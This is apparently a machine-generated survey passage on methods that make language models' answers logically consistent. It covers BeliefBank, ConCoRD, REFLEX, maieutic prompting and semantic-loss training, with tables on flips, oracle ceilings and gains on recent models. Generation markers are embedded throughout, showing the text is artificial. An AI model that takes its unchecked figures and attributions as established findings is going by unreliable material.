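The consistency figures aren't comparable between rows. BeliefBank and ConCoRD count violations of written rules, REFLEX counts violations of rules that the base model accepts, and the case-file test scores whole bundles of questions. A bundle fails if it contains a single contradiction, so the case-file score starts lower and has more room to rise.

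The most consistent answers aren't always the most accurate. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* breaks down the repaired answers by subject. Answers about time were the most consistent, at 0.93, but their accuracy was 0.78. Answers about relations between entities had a lower consistency of 0.90 and a higher accuracy of 0.82.

### Why the accuracy gains differ

In BeliefBank, most errors were false "yes" answers that often contradicted several correct ones, and the answer key came largely from the rules the solver enforced. ConVQA, the set of image questions, has a similar advantage because, according to Mitchell and colleagues, its builders designed each group of questions so that any wrong answer implies an inconsistency.

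REFLEX had less room to improve accuracy because its baseline already resolves, without a solver, the contradictions that most affect the accuracy score. If the base model accepts two answer options, the baseline picks the one with the higher confidence. If the model rejects them all, the baseline picks the one rejected with the least confidence. REFLEX can improve on the baseline's choice only when the rest of the graph contains evidence that the original confidences don't reflect.

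Kassner and colleagues give an example in which enforcing consistency corrects an answer. When asked whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth, the model labeled both claims true and gave the spider a higher confidence score. But it also labeled as true that spiders don't give live birth, that mammals do, and that a giraffe is a mammal. The solver marked the claim that spiders give live birth as false, which changed the answer to the giraffe.

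Most repairs in REFLEX probably don't change the answer. Its consistency score covers every rule in a graph with hundreds of statements, whereas accuracy depends only on the few statements that represent answer options. Correcting a belief about melting, for instance, raises accuracy only if it changes which option is chosen. Accuracy can therefore stay the same even if many intermediate beliefs improve. The experiment doesn't measure how many of the intermediate beliefs are true.

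Each additional relation can help identify the error. Suppose a system asks for the same fact in several equivalent wordings, each answered correctly 80% of the time with independent errors, and keeps the majority answer. With two wordings and a coin toss for ties, accuracy stays at 80%. With three it rises to about 90%, and with five to 94%, without using the model's confidence in its answers. If the errors all come from one mistaken belief, more wordings don't help.

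The studies roughly fit this pattern. BeliefBank, with about 147 facts per entity, gained more F1 with each batch of questions. The image test has about nine questions per image. On Natural Questions, ConCoRD compares the candidates with a single added sentence and gains about 2 points. These tests also differ in their models, questions and scoring, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of relations.

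Maieutic prompting raises accuracy partly by adding information. GPT-3's direct answers on Com2Sense were not far above chance, and the explanations brought out knowledge missing from those answers. *Maieutic Prompting* also reports results for methods that add explanations without a solver, which gained less than 4 points. The rest of maieutic prompting's gain comes from the deeper tree and the entailment model, as well as from removing contradictions.

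### How often ConCoRD's changes were right

Mitchell and colleagues counted good and bad flips in one experiment of each type:

| Test | Base model | Good flips | Bad flips | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and plants | Macaw-3B | 723 | 277 | 72% |
| Images | LXMERT | 576 | 238 | 71% |
| Natural Questions | T5-3B | 168 | 69 | 71% |

In every test, about seven in ten changes were right, close to the 75% in the negation example. The counts for images and Natural Questions leave out changes that didn't affect the score, such as replacing one wrong answer with another.

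This is much better than changing answers at random. LXMERT's first answer was right on 65.6% of the image questions, and its second answer was right on another 16.8%. Switching to the second answer on randomly chosen questions would therefore produce about one good flip for every four bad ones.

The same number of flips can change accuracy and F1 by different amounts. On the image questions, 576 good flips and 238 bad ones gave a net gain of 338 correct answers out of 6,751, which matches the 5-point rise in accuracy. For Macaw-3B, the net gain of 446 correct answers was only 3.5% of the 12,636 facts, but F1 rose by 7.6 points because most of the facts are false and F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers.

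Bad flips also limit how much ConCoRD can improve accuracy. If Macaw-3B accepted about as many true statements after the repair as before, its F1 scores imply that it started with roughly 800 errors and ended with about 350. ConCoRD would then have corrected around nine in ten of the original errors and created most of those that remained. Avoiding bad flips would therefore matter more on this test than finding more contradictions.

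On the other tests, Mitchell and colleagues report the score of an oracle that always picks the best of the base model's candidates. That score shows the most a system could gain by choosing among them.

| Base model | Raw | ConCoRD | Best candidate | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 0.656 | 0.706 | 0.824 | 30% |
| ViLT | 0.784 | 0.804 | 0.882 | 20% |
| T5-Small | 0.207 | 0.225 | 0.281 | 24% |
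| T5-Large | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.393 | 18% |
| T5-3B | 0.332 | 0.351 | 0.423 | 21% |

The 30% for LXMERT is a net gain. LXMERT's second answer was correct on about 1,134 questions, and ConCoRD switched to it on 576 of them, or about half, but it also changed 238 correct answers to wrong ones.

Even the oracle fails on the 17.6% of image questions for which neither of LXMERT's candidate answers was right. On Natural Questions, T5-3B's best candidates reached an F1 of only 0.423, so most of its shortfall comes from missing or incomplete candidates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that ConCoRD falls short of the oracle on Natural Questions partly because the questions and sentences are more complex than those in their other tests.

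### Training the model on the constraints

Training can also make a model's answers more consistent, but early attempts brought little or no gain in accuracy. Kassner and colleagues list several methods that reported no gain, including a 2019 method by Li and colleagues that penalised inconsistency during training. They also list one from 2020 that reported a slight gain.

Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, train with a semantic loss, which penalises a model for giving probability to combinations of answers that break a rule. For a rule α, the loss is

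$$L(\alpha) = -\log \sum_{z \text{ satisfies } \alpha}\; \prod_{z_i = 1} p_i \prod_{z_i = 0} (1-p_i)$$

Here *z* is an assignment of truth values and *p*ᵢ is the model's probability that statement *i* is true. Suppose the model gives "a sparrow is a bird" a probability of 0.95 and "a sparrow has feet" 0.40. The rule that birds have feet fails only if the first statement is true and the second is false, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. The rule holds with probability 0.43, so the loss is −ln 0.43 = 0.84.

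Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss. As with a solver, the model could also reduce it by becoming less confident that a sparrow is a bird. If the training data state that a sparrow is a bird, only the assignment with both statements true counts, so lowering that confidence no longer helps. That assignment has a probability of 0.38, which gives a loss of 0.97.

Calanzone and colleagues compared their method with ConCoRD on the BeliefBank facts, using Macaw-Large for both. They trained on some of the 1,072 calibration facts and tested on the usual 85 entities. "Condition facts" are facts that appear as the condition of a rule.

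| Method | Training facts | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large | None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| ConCoRD | None | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary training | Condition facts | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | Condition facts | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary training | 5% of all facts | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Semantic loss | 5% of all facts | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 10% of all facts | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | 10% of all facts | 0.89 | 0.93 |
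| Ordinary training | 75% of all facts | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | 75% of all facts | 0.95 | 0.98 |

With the condition facts, the semantic loss beat ConCoRD on both measures. Ordinary training on the same facts failed because most of them are false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. With 5% of all the facts (about 54), the semantic loss raised consistency by 9 points and did not change F1.

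Ordinary training on 10% of the facts (about 107), without any rules or relations, reached the same F1 as ConCoRD. Much of the accuracy gain on this dataset may therefore come from correcting general habits, such as accepting odd statements about animals, that a small number of labels can also fix. Calanzone and colleagues suggest that their method works partly because the training and test facts are so similar.

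The comparison also favours training because the semantic loss uses BeliefBank's written rules, which produced most of the answer key, while ConCoRD has to infer its relations. Even with the written rules, ConCoRD's solver scored below the best trained model on both measures. ConCoRD also used labels from the same calibration set to tune its settings.

At answer time, the trained model took 2,405 seconds on BeliefBank and ConCoRD took 3,669, about 50% longer. The trained model's time excludes training, which a developer does only once. Training requires access to the weights and a list of correct rules, and Calanzone and colleagues warn that wrong rules can damage the model. Training can also affect unrelated text. When they trained Llama-2 7B on negations and implications together, its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2. They don't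 consider this harmful to fluency.

The same tests show how far accuracy and consistency can diverge. F1 here is measured on a set of facts, and the last column shows how often the model gave opposite labels to a statement and its negation.

| Model | F1 | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Llama-2 7B, trained on negations | 0.22 | 0.48 |
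| Llama-2 7B, trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Llama-2 7B, trained on both | 0.75 | 0.82 |

The model trained on implications labeled almost all the facts correctly, but it gave a statement and its negation the same label 99% of the time. Training on negations alone made the model more consistent and slightly less accurate. Before training, the larger Llama model was more accurate than the smaller one but less consistent about negations.

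A solver enforces the rules more directly, but Calanzone and colleagues point out that it does so only within one call. If the system sends the same fact again alongside different questions, the solver may assign it a different truth value. They suggest running a solver on the trained model's answers.

### Whether stronger models still benefit

A stronger model makes fewer errors, so repair can add fewer points. The negation example shows the effect if the errors stay independent and confidence still favours the right answer in 75% of clashes:

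| Accuracy before | Pairs that clash | Accuracy after | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 72% | 30% |
| 80% | 32% | 88% | 40% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 97.4% | 48% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 99.5% | 50% |

The accuracy gain falls from 12 points to half a point, but the share of errors removed rises. That share won't rise if a stronger model's remaining errors come mostly from mistaken beliefs it applies consistently, because those errors don't make its answers contradict each other.

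The experiments with ConCoRD give mixed evidence on whether stronger models benefit less. It removed about 15% of LXMERT's errors on the image questions but only 9% of the errors made by ViLT, the stronger model. On the animal and plant questions, Macaw-3B's lead over Macaw-Large shrank only from 2.4 F1 points to 1.7. Mitchell and colleagues take this to suggest that even very large models could benefit, but a comparison of models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters is weak evidence about models many times larger.

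No one seems to have published a test of BeliefBank, ConCoRD, maieutic prompting or REFLEX on a language model from 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence comes from other repair methods. CGD-PD gained 4.4 points on GPT-5.2, and a repair with an entailment model gained 2.8 points on average across the 17 models in *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*.

The solver repair in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points on all five models in the main test. Without repair, the models scored within a narrow range, from 74% to 80%. The more accurate ones gained no less than the others, but none of the five is a current frontier model.

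Much of the consistency gain in that test did little for accuracy. On DeepSeek-R1, replacing each conflicting answer with UNKNOWN raised consistency by 32 points and accuracy by 2. Asking the model to repair the conflict instead added another 6 points of consistency and another 3 of accuracy. Switching an answer to UNKNOWN removes the contradiction even when UNKNOWN is wrong, while asking for a repair gives the model a chance to find the right label.

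Majority voting's one-point lead in accuracy over repair must come from questions with definite answers, because DeepSeek-R1's F1 on the UNKNOWN label fell from 0.60 to 0.56 with voting and rose to 0.66 with repair. The paper also describes combining the two by having the solver discard any sampled answer that would cause a contradiction, then voting among the rest. It reports no results for this combination.

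Some recent models still make errors that comparing their answers could expose. In most of the question families that GPT-5.4 failed in Gu and Chen's tests, it answered the base question correctly but gave a conflicting, wrong answer to a rewording. Repairing these conflicts could raise accuracy if the system recognised how the questions were related. Repair could improve o4-mini's accuracy only slightly, because that model rarely failed a family.

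Stronger models may also gain more from a solver when the main difficulty is stating the constraints correctly. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) has models write code that turns a user's constraints and preferences into a MaxSAT problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro benefited substantially from this, while weaker models were less reliable, especially on problems with more constraints. The task doesn't involve repairing a model's own answers, so the evidence is indirect.
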